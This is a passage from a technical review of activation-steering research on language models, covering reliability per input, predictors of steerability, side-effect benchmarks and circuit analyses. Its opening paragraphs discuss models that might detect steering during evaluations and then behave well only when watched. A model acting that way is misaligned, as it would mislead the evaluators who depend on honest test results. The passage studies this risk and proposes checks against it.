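The suppression of test awareness differs from these experiments in ways that make it less likely to be detected. Lindsey told the model that an injection might occur and asked about it, whereas nothing in a honeypot mentions injection. The detection experiments added a concept, while the suppression experiments subtracted one, which may leave less to notice. On the other hand, Anthropic subtracted its vectors at every token, while Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected theirs at only one. Fonseca Rivera and Africa argue that safety evaluators should no longer assume that models cannot detect steering.

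If a model did notice the steering, it would most obviously infer that researchers were examining it. The vector would then reduce its test awareness while noticing the steering increased it, and researchers would underestimate how much awareness restrains the model. A model with harmful aims could also behave well whenever it detected steering. In both cases, a small rise in misbehaviour would be falsely reassuring.

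Anthropic's random-direction control addresses only part of this problem. The directions came from the autoencoder, so they probably resembled meaningful concepts more than random noise would. If noticing a disturbance made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave, steering with these directions should have produced some harmful actions. But the control could not have shown whether noticing made the model more careful, because the rate of harmful actions was already zero without steering.

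Researchers could test for it by applying the same random directions to a model that misbehaves more often, such as Claude Sonnet 4, and checking whether it misbehaves less. They could also search the natural language descriptions of steered activations for references to tampering, or ask the steered model about tampering in a separate copy of the conversation. A denial would be weak evidence, because the refusal directions strongly affect such answers.

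## Which behaviours can be steered reliably

Most of the results so far, including those on Claude, are averages over many questions or scenarios. An average can rise even when the vector does nothing on many inputs and has the opposite of the intended effect on others. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at the inputs one by one. They applied Contrastive Activation Addition, which Panickssery and colleagues had tested on seven behaviours, to 40 datasets.

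### One slope per question

Most of the datasets come from a collection of questions that a language model wrote to test other models. Each dataset covers one trait or opinion, such as narcissism, interest in science, political liberalism or a desire for power, and gives two possible answers to each question. Tan and colleagues computed a vector from 40% of the questions in each dataset and tested it on 50%. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, both now several generations old.

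Their measure starts from the gap between two logits,

m = logit(target answer) − logit(opposite answer)

They recorded m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line is the steerability. Because the strengths λ are symmetric around zero, it equals

s = Σ λ·m(λ) / Σ λ²

A dataset's steerability is the average of the slopes for its questions, so it can be positive even when many of those slopes are negative. For example, if m rises steadily from −3 to 3 on one question and falls steadily from 1.5 to −1.5 on another, the slopes are 2 and −1, and their average is 0.5.

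In every dataset, Tan and colleagues found some inputs with negative slopes, which they call anti-steerable. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. On questions about accepting a new, equally harmless goal, most slopes lay around a clearly positive value. On myopic reward, one of Panickssery and colleagues' original seven behaviours, the slopes formed two separate clusters. A poor choice of layer does not explain the failures, because the worst datasets had nearly the same best layer as the others.

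Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on 36 of the datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

These shares count any drop in m, however small, and a small drop often leaves the chosen answer unchanged. A vector with no systematic effect would lower m on about half of the inputs, so a share of 50% can mean the vector is useless rather than harmful. The two clusters for myopic reward are more worrying because they suggest the vector has real and opposite effects on different questions.

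### The letter of the answer

Part of the variation comes from which letter stands for the target answer. Suppose each unit of steering strength raises m by b because of the behaviour, and also raises the logit of "B" relative to "A" by p. The slope is then b + p when the target answer is B and b − p when it is A. With b = 1 and p = 2, the slopes are 3 and −1. If each letter is the target for half of the inputs, the average slope is 1, so steering looks successful even though half of the inputs move the wrong way.

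Tan and colleagues balanced the answer letters A and B when they computed their vectors, and also balanced "Yes" and "No" where those were the answers. They still found large differences in how well steering worked towards each answer. The vector for accepting a neutral goal worked better when the target answer was B, while one for self-awareness worked better when it was A. Most datasets were easier to steer towards "Yes". In some datasets, the answer's letter and whether it was "Yes" or "No" explained much of the variation in steering between inputs, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

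Existing corrections for a model's preference for one letter do not solve this, because they adjust the value of m before steering and the problem is how fast m changes.

### Changed prompts and other models

Developers usually apply a vector with prompts that differ from those used to compute it. Tan and colleagues imitated this by adding a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans", to the system prompt or the user's message.

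Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompt mostly stayed easy to steer when the prompt changed. The rank correlation between steerability before and after the prompt change was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the effect, which shrank on average, especially in Qwen, and fell far below its original size on some datasets.

Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. The correlation between the behaviour gap and transfer success was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. This is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

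The two models largely agreed on which datasets were steerable (rank correlation 0.77), and smaller checks on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B gave similar results. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Because each behaviour had only one set of questions, the cause could be the behaviour itself or the way the questions present it. The conclusion may not extend to function vectors, whose results varied widely between models in Da Silva and colleagues' tests.

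### Agreement and separation

If steerability depends on the dataset, the activations used to compute a steering vector might predict whether it will work. Braun and colleagues tested two measures of these activations as predictors.

The first is the agreement between contrast pairs. Let Δ_i be the difference between the two activations of pair i, and let v be the average of these differences. The agreement is

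(1/N) Σ cos(Δ_i, v)

where cos is the cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two invented datasets with two pairs each show how it works:

| Differences | Steering vector | Agreement | Average length of the differences, divided by that of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) | (1, 0) | 0.995 | 1.005 |
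| (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | 3.2 |

In the first dataset, the steering vector is close to both differences. In the second, the two differences nearly cancel, and the remaining vector points mainly along the second axis, where the first difference has no component.

Braun, whose thesis extends the paper, reports that on real data the ratio in the last column was around 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. When all differences have the same length, agreement is 1 divided by this ratio, so these values correspond to roughly 0.5 and less than 0.25. Even on the best datasets, the difference for a typical pair therefore points about 60 degrees away from the vector.

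The second measure is separation. Braun projected the positive and negative activations onto the line through their two means and computed

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √[(variance⁺ + variance⁻)/2]

If the means are 1 and −1 and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1, and a threshold halfway between the means would put about 31% of the activations in the wrong group, assuming both groups are normally distributed.

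Higher agreement and higher d′ were both associated with larger steering effects and fewer reversed inputs, with statistically significant rank correlations. Classifiers trained on the same activations separated the two groups almost completely, even on datasets where steering worked badly. This is only weak evidence that the information is present along another direction, because a linear classifier with 4,096 weights can separate 1,000 points under almost any labelling.

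Braun computed vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which combined an instruction, five worked examples and a filled-in answer in different ways. Instructions and examples made the differences agree much more. With an instruction and no filled-in answer, ten pairs were enough for a nearly stable vector on most datasets. Yet no kind of prompt steered clearly better than the others, and between 29% and 43% of inputs moved the wrong way. An instruction that is the same in every pair adds the same difference each time, so it can raise agreement without improving the vector. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing datasets that share a prompt format, but raising agreement does not by itself improve a vector.

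### Predictors on newer models

In September 2026, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested more measures on six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion weights. They used 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, computed the measures on one half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half. Their main new measure is a signal-to-noise ratio:

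SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative ones)

It resembles d′, but it counts the spread in every direction, not only along v. The table gives rank correlations with steerability across all combinations of dataset and layer. The last two columns pool the models and remove the average differences between layers or between datasets.

| Measure | Range over six models | Layer differences removed | Dataset differences removed |
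|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Agreement | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.08 to 0.29 | −0.05 | 0.20 |

Manifold capacity reflects how few random dimensions are enough to keep the two groups apart, and intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the differences occupy. Neither predicted better than the simpler measures. Bhattarai and Alhanai call the signal-to-noise ratio the best predictor. It was the best on five of the six models by linear correlation, but agreement did slightly better on all six by rank correlation.

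The last column shows that the correlation holds after dataset differences are removed, so either measure can help to choose a layer for a given dataset. However, neither reliably predicts whether steering will work. Across all models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a linear correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which leaves about 42% of the variation unexplained.

To find out why these measures work, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a known concept direction plus a random selection of other directions. They computed v as usual and checked how closely it matched the true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with this match, −0.33 with the number of other active directions, and almost zero with how much the directions overlapped. So a low ratio may mean that the average has missed the true direction. But the artificial data always contained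 a true direction, and a real behaviour may not have one.

### Which text the activations come from

The earlier sections describe vectors from answer letters, whole answers and the end of a prompt. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (July 2026) compared sources like these directly. They steered Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to mention things such as cats or coffee, to adopt a style, to refuse, or to give nonsensical answers. A steered answer counted as a success if it showed the target behaviour and remained readable.

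For the emoji style, the researchers extracted steering vectors from three sources: an instruction to use emojis followed by a question, the same text with an emoji-filled answer added, and that answer alone. They used either the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens. They tried the same layers and strengths for each source and kept the best result.

| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
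|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Vectors taken from the end of the prompt were the strongest on average, although in Qwen, averaging over the prompt and answer worked slightly better (52.7% against 50.6%). Vectors taken from the answer alone were the weakest, even though the answer displayed the behaviour most plainly. Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful activations occur when the model is about to produce the behaviour, rather than afterwards.

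They tested this with texts that break off just before the target. For dogs, one text ended with "Before bed, I like to settle down with my". In all three models, the best vectors came from the last activation of such a text when an instruction and three complete examples preceded the text. They also propose subtracting the activation on the same unfinished text without the material that points to the target, which removes what the two activations have in common. They report cleaner and more stable vectors than with the usual contrasts.

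These results seem to contradict Braun's, in which the kind of prompt hardly mattered. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Braun took every activation either at the end of the prompt or at the answer letter, so he never tried the weak sources in the table. He also scored the model's choice between two answers, whereas Ye and colleagues had the model write new text. The persona vectors study, which averaged activations over answers, also reached a different conclusion about source text, but it compared sources on only a few traits.

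### Side effects of 23 methods

A vector that reliably produces its target may still damage something else. AxBench checked only relevance and fluency. SteeringSafety, a benchmark published in 2026, looks for unintended changes in nine areas of safety-related behaviour, but only when steering towards a selected set of safety concepts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced SteerScope, a benchmark that tests both whether a method produces its target and whether it damages something else. It covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the two Gemma 2 models and the 500 concepts from AxBench.

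SteerScope has eleven measures of side effects. They cover relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following precise instructions, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The overall loss is the average

D = (1/11) Σ (score without steering − score with steering) / (range of the score)

with the sign reversed where a lower score is better. A value of 0.12 means an average loss of 12 percentage points. It could come from eleven losses of 12 points or from two losses of 66 points and no other change, so the average cannot replace the separate scores.

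Both the presence of the concept and the losses generally grew with steering strength. At the strength that gave it the best average AxBench score, Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method with variable strength raised the concept score by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with overall losses of 0.11 and 0.12. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a generated prompt while also causing a smaller overall loss. This held for more than 99.8% of a million random ways of weighting the eleven measures, and for about 90% when the weights favoured only a few of them.

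The next table shows results for the 9-billion-parameter model on 50 concepts, with one steering strength per method. All figures are changes in a score that ranges from 0 to 2. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
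| Fixed blunt prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | 0.70 | −0.03 |
| Variable strength, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Variable strength, one layer | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Vector, RePS | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 1.27 | 0.22 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
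| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Prompts also have side effects. The blunt prompt instructed the model to bring in the concept even where it made no sense, and it reduced relevance more than either version with variable strength. Some of this loss comes from the task itself, because an answer about sorting a list becomes less relevant once it mentions apple trees.

Vectors computed from English text also introduced the concept in other languages, but most methods damaged the output more than they did in English. On the smaller model, the difference-in-means method reduced relevance by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and reduced fluency by 0.26 and 0.58 points respectively.

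Weak steering sometimes raised the smaller model's accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU. Reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the direction itself must have mattered, not just the disturbance. Rankings of the methods also depended on the measure. Refusal of harmless requests was weakly or even negatively related to most other losses, so a method that appears to preserve accuracy may still change refusals, as Tang and colleagues' sycophancy vector did.

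### Failures of steering or of one recipe

The studies by Tan, Braun and their colleagues all computed steering vectors as a difference in means and used multiple-choice questions. Defenders of steering can argue that many of the failures come from this method, and that training the vectors or using better data would reduce them.

SteerScope supports the first half of that reply. Methods that learn their intervention generally had a better balance of effect and damage than methods that only average activations or look up a direction. In the table, the difference-in-means vector lost 0.83 points of relevance for each point of concept gained, while the RePS vector lost 0.48. Both methods add one fixed vector at the same layer, so the difference comes from how the vector is computed. Training doesn't guarantee a good balance, however, since a steering vector trained with the plain objective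 from AxBench gained only 0.19 points of concept on this model and lost 0.70 points of relevance.

The evidence is mixed on whether better training data makes steering more reliable. Ye and colleagues more than doubled the success rate by building vectors from prompts instead of answers. But Braun concludes that better data cannot fix unreliability, because some behaviours lack a common direction. His experiment does not fully support this conclusion. He tried seven prompt formats on the same questions in one model, but did not collect better questions. He also tested all the vectors in one format, which may have favoured the vectors built from that format.

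The reply is largely right about average strength and side effects. We don't yet know whether it also holds for reversed inputs, because SteerScope does not count them. Someone could settle this by training vectors on Tan and colleagues' datasets and measuring the slope for each question. If a third of the inputs still moved the wrong way, the cause would more likely be adding the same vector to every input, or how the model represents the behaviour, which the next section examines.

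### Checks before trusting a vector

These results suggest several tests for anyone who plans to rely on a steering vector:

1. **Measure agreement or the signal-to-noise ratio at several layers.** Both need only the activations already collected for the vector. No study offers a cut-off, so the values are most useful for comparing layers, or for comparing behaviours in the same format.
2. **Recompute the vector from different subsets of the data.** In Braun's experiments, 150 pairs usually gave a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all 500, though the 150 were part of the 500, which raises the figure. With only 24 labelled answers per concept, the difference in means improved Gemma 2 2B's overall score by 0.03 on average in SteerScope, and this gain typically varied by 0.04 between subsets.
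3. **Look at single inputs.** Plot the slope for each held-out question and report the share below zero. Then split the results by answer letter, by "Yes" and "No", and by any other cue that might matter.
4. **Add random vectors of the same length.** If they change the behaviour as much, the effect does not depend on the direction.
5. **Test under the conditions of use.** This means the real system prompt, the users' languages and free text instead of multiple choice.
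6. **Measure side effects at every strength under consideration.** The tests should cover accuracy on unrelated tasks and refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. A single average can hide a large change in one of them.
7. **Compare the vector with a carefully written prompt on the same measures.** If the prompt does as well with less damage, the vector is worth its cost mainly where users might override the prompt, or where an instruction would disturb the behaviour under study, as it does with test awareness.

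## What the network does with an added direction

When a vector reliably makes a model refuse, it is tempting to call it the model's refusal direction. That name implies that the model represents refusal as this direction, which goes beyond the steering result. It also requires that:

- later layers respond to the vector as they respond to the concept, instead of reaching the same output in another way;
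- the model itself moves its activations in this direction, and about this far, when the concept is present;
- the direction keeps its meaning at other strengths and in combination with other directions.

Steering can succeed even with a direction that the model doesn't otherwise use. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and a later layer switches on a behaviour when their sum exceeds 2. In ordinary use, text about the target concept raises the first number from 0 to 3, and the second number always stays at 0. Adding (0, 3) to the activation still switches on the behaviour, just as adding (3, 0) does.

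Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested whether steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B represent those concepts. If a vector for apple trees represents apple trees, a sparse autoencoder should break it down into directions that include the one labelled "apple trees". Across four steering methods and five layers, the top 20 directions included the matching one at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. However, a failed match may reflect a bad label, since Jørgensen and Hansen found that directions with machine-written labels often fail to produce what the label describes.

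### Where a refusal vector goes

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how vectors that affect refusal act on the rest of the network. They treated the model as a web of connections, each running from the output of one component to the input of a later one, and searched for the connections that matter:

1. Run the model on the same text with and without the vector, and find the positions where the two runs favour different next tokens.
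2. For each connection, estimate how far its steered value alone would move the model towards the steered run's token.
3. Keep the connections with the largest effects. These form the circuit.
4. Steer the model again while holding all other connections at their unsteered values.

The last step gives a measure called faithfulness,

F = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m is the average logit gap between the steered and the unsteered token, C is the circuit, M is the whole model and ∅ means that no connection carries the effect. A circuit with F = 1 reproduces the full effect. To reach 0.85, Gemma 2 2B needed about 10% of its connections, Llama 3.2 3B 11% and Qwen 3 8B 8%. The remaining connections had almost no effect by themselves.

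In Gemma and Llama, the researchers compared a difference-in-means vector with two trained vectors at the same layer. The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by about 90% or more, and each circuit also carried most of the effect of the other two vectors. A random circuit twice the size carried less than 10%. Yet the vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, or angles of 65 to 84 degrees. They plausibly share a part that the circuit responds to and differ in parts that matter less. This seems more likely than the model having at least three refusal directions.

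Deleting parts of the vectors gave similar evidence. Cheng and colleagues ranked the numbers in each vector by their estimated influence on the output. They could set about 85% of the numbers to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama while keeping most of the effect. The remaining positions also overlapped across the three vectors more than expected by chance.

Arithmetic explains some of this robustness. Deleting the smallest 80% of the vector's numbers also preserved most of the effect. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the largest 20% account for about 65% of the squared length, and the reduced vector still has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original. Only robustness beyond this suggests that the effect depends on a small part of the vector.

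The researchers then blocked different routes through the network, separating which positions attention heads draw from (their weights) from what they copy (their values). The table shows how much of the steering effect blocking each route removed, averaged across the three models.

| Blocked route | Loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention weights | 8.8% |
| All changes to attention values | 64.0% |
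| The vector's direct contribution to attention values | 47.0% |
| The vector's direct contribution to MLPs | 45.2% |

The vector thus worked mainly by changing what the heads copy and what the MLPs compute, and it barely changed which tokens the heads attend to. This may be partly because the researchers added it at every token. Adding a vector s changes each token's key by W_K s, which shifts every attention score for a query q by the same amount, q · W_K s, and softmax ignores a constant added to all scores. The query also changes, and that change does not cancel, but adding the vector at only one token might affect attention weights more.

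The vector passes through fixed matrices in each attention head, so its direct contribution to the head's output has the same direction on any text and varies only in magnitude. Cheng and colleagues compared these contributions with the model's output vectors to see which words they favoured. In Gemma, the top words for one head included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety", even for a trained vector that favoured fragments such as "httphttps" when it was compared with the output vectors directly. At least one other head counteracted the steering by removing concepts related to harm.

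These results suggest that later layers process the vectors as related to refusal rather than as an arbitrary disturbance. But the circuits were found by comparing steered runs with unsteered ones, so they don't show that the model uses the same circuits when it refuses without steering. The study also covers only one behaviour and one layer per model, and it doesn't establish what the MLPs do with the vector.

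### A changed state or a changed answer

Suppose a model keeps a running total of 4, and the next instruction is to add 3. An intervention makes it answer 8 instead of 7. The intervention may have changed the stored total to 5, or it may only have made the answer "8" more likely. Changing the instruction to "add 1" would distinguish these possibilities. The model would answer 6 if the stored total were now 5, but the intervention would still favour 8 if it had only made that answer more likely.

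Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) based a test on this principle in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to follow a sequence of moves among eight states and write down the state after each move. Each state consisted of one of four positions and a bit, 0 or 1, that depended on the order of the moves. They then edited the activation at the token that recorded the bit, without changing the token itself. They took the difference between the mean activations for the two values of the bit, kept only its component within a set of 16 directions, and added that component to the activation.

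In two versions of the task, the model's next state followed from the edited bit 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the model's prediction changed accordingly. Results were similar in Mistral 7B. Adding a difference in means can therefore change the value a model uses in its next computation. But these models had learned to write out each intermediate state, which gave the researchers a known place to edit.

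Shih and colleagues next tried function vectors, the sums of attention-head outputs that can stand in for worked examples. In the state-tracking model, a function vector produced the intended next state on 64% of new problems in one version of the task, not far below the 80% for the direct edit. But it changed the activation very differently. It was more than twice as long as the edit, its cosine similarity with the edit was only 0.25, and at most 13% of its squared length lay within the 16 directions.

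For ordinary language tasks, nobody knows where the model stores the task, so the researchers used a weaker test. If a function vector recreates the activation the model produces when performing the task, copying that activation should also work, and so should a vector of natural size. They started with prompts whose worked examples had shuffled answers and intervened at the last token. Qwen had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama had to translate English words into Spanish. The table shows the average gain in the right answer's log-probability relative to an alternative. A value of 1 is the gain from copying the activations of a correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

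| Intervention | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct prompt's activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector, usual size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Other meaningful directions and a random one, same length | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

The function vector worked only when it was 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations on correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. At these lengths, only the task's own vector worked in Llama. In Qwen, three other meaningful directions worked slightly better than the task's vector, though a random direction worked less well.

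These results seem to contradict those of Hendel and colleagues, who copied a single activation and kept most of the accuracy from examples. But they chose the layer at which copying worked best, whereas Shih and colleagues chose an early layer at which the function vector worked well. The shuffled examples also remained in the prompt, so later layers could still read them. At the early layer, the last token may not yet hold the task in a usable form. If so, the vector supplies early, and at high strength, what the model would normally build up over several layers.

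Two further tests count against the idea that the vector sets up a lasting representation of the task. When Shih and colleagues subtracted the vector a few layers after adding it, the task-specific effect disappeared, so the layers in between had not turned it into a state that could persist without it. When they changed which label stood for which answer, the unsteered models adapted, but the vector still partly pushed the steered models towards the old label. The main comparison covered only one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked well there. The results show that steering can succeed without recreating a natural activation, but not how often successful steering does recreate one.

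### One vector, four behaviours

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026), John Hewitt of Columbia University tested whether a direction keeps its meaning. He used gradient descent to train a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. At each strength, the vector produces only one of the four behaviours, such as negative sentiment. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

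Hewitt directs these results at two parts of the linear representation hypothesis, as Chris Olah of Anthropic stated it in 2024:

- **Intensity as scaling:** more of a direction means more of its concept, so doubling a vector for negative sentiment should give more negative sentiment, not a different behaviour.
- **Composition as addition:** concepts combine by adding their directions, so the sum of two vectors should produce both behaviours.

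Neither rule holds for Hewitt's vectors, but his results do not refute other parts of the hypothesis. Adding the vectors clearly did steer the model, and the results do not show that linear probes fail to read concepts. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear, which is the weak version of the hypothesis, but he objects to relying on linearity as a general rule.

The results may not refute even the two rules, depending on what the vectors contain. Hewitt takes the results as evidence of highly nonlinear processing, but a linear system can produce the same pattern if a vector mixes several concepts and only the strongest one shows in the output. For example, a vector of strength α could give four behaviours the logits α − 1, 2α − 4, 3α − 9 and 4α − 16, while an ordinary answer has a logit of 0.

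| Strength α | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 | Behaviour 3 | Behaviour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **1** | 0 | −3 | −8 |
| 4 | 3 | **4** | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 8 | **9** | 8 |
| 8 | 7 | 12 | 15 | **16** |

Every logit rises in proportion to α, yet a different behaviour has the highest logit in each row. The second experiment has a similar explanation. If one vector changes the logits of behaviours A, B and C by 3, −3 and 2, and another changes them by −3, 3 and 2, the first vector produces A and the second produces B. Their sum changes the logits by 0, 0 and 4, so it produces C.

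In this linear case, both rules hold for the underlying concepts but fail for the vectors, because each vector's name describes only its most visible effect and leaves out the rest of its contents. This explanation is less convincing for behaviours that can appear together, since a text can be both negative and in capital letters. Measuring the four concepts in the activations at each strength would help decide between the two explanations. Under either one, producing a behaviour at one strength is not enough to show that a direction represents it.

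### Natural and trained directions

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that Hewitt's vectors are artificial. A search through thousands of dimensions can find directions that have strange effects but that the model never produces on its own. Such directions would be weak evidence about the ones it uses in ordinary text.

Hewitt anticipates this reply and rejects it. He sees no reason to consider a difference in means or a sparse-autoencoder direction more natural, and he calls means of activations in high-dimensional spaces "odd, unnatural objects" themselves. He adds that trained vectors steer better and damage the text less. He argues that anyone who relies on the distinction should define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples, though he accepts that such a definition may exist.

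A 2026 post by Africa offers reasons why difference-in-means vectors should work, including an argument that they are natural in some sense. This argument is appealing under the linear picture, because if two sets of texts differ on average in only one concept, subtracting their mean activations leaves a multiple of that concept's direction, which is the change that the model itself makes between the two sets. Hewitt finds some merit in Africa's intuition but replies that these vectors steer less well than trained ones and that adding them does not necessarily make a natural change.

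Hewitt's point about performance does not settle the matter, because training optimises a vector for its effect on the output, and such a vector can steer well without resembling anything in the model's ordinary activations. Results from Shih and colleagues support his other point. Their function vectors came from averages of natural activity but worked only at many times the natural size. Their comparison also suggests a way to measure naturalness, which is to check whether the model makes a change in the same direction, at the same place and of about the same size when it handles the concept without steering.

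Naturally occurring representations do not always follow the two rules either. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found that the days of the week form a circle in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The average of all seven days is at the centre of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any day. A vector from the centre to Wednesday gives Wednesday at its normal length, but at twice that length it ends outside the circle, and it isn't clear what that point would mean.

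Neurons provide evidence on the other side. The model uses their output vectors in ordinary text, so these directions are natural by any reasonable definition. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Hewitt's results do not exclude this kind of regularity, but his vectors show that we cannot assume it for every direction that steers.

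### Exchanging one concept for another

The strongest positive evidence comes from an experiment that exchanges concepts already present in the activations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic first found a direction for each word in the vocabulary of Claude models. They measured how small changes to an activation at layer ℓ affect the final activations at the same and later tokens, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

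J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The direction for a word w at layer ℓ is v_w = Jᵀu_w, where u_w is the word's output vector. Adding a little of this direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say the word now or later. To exchange two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each direction an activation contains and swap the two amounts. For example, if "spider" is the direction (1, 0, 0) and "ant" is (0, 1, 0), the activation (5, 1, 3) becomes (1, 5, 3). The swap leaves the rest of the activation unchanged and uses only amounts the model itself produced.

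Researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction was prominent in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped that direction for the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that required an unspoken intermediate step, swapping directions produced the answer that matched the new direction in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

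Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers directly, to test whether the "ant" direction simply contains some of the direction for "6". Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the answer.

They also tested whether the same swap works for different questions, much as Shih and colleagues changed the next move while keeping the edited state. After they replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked for each, which a push towards one particular answer could not have achieved. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and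 poorly for numbers, and it failed mostly where the original concept's direction had been weak before the intervention.

Another test examined difference-in-means vectors directly. For each unspoken intermediate concept, the researchers took the average activation over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all such concepts. They split each vector into a combination of 25 word directions, which typically accounted for 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. They then swapped concepts along each part separately on 90 questions.

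| Directions exchanged | Answers that followed the exchange |
|---|---|
| Word directions alone | 60% |
| Part of the difference in means made of word directions | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's word directions held at their original values | 6% |

Most of the difference in means therefore had little effect on the answer, and the rest worked mainly by reactivating the word directions in later layers. As with the refusal vectors, a small part had a large effect, which helps explain how a difference in means can steer a model without matching the direction the model uses.

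Exchanging one concept's direction for another did not affect every use of the concept. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" in its activations. When they asked for the language of the passage, the model output "French", and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it output Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that interrupted the text. Results on eight passages followed this pattern, although the direction for the language's name was about equally present in all the tasks.

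The model's reports and its writing also differed when it handled text with a fixed line width. Replacing the directions for character counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties changed the count it reported from 46 to 65, but it still broke its lines in the same place. The model evidently holds information about the language and the line length in more than one form. It uses the word directions when it has to report that information or reason with it, while its routine writing depends on something else that the replacement does not change.
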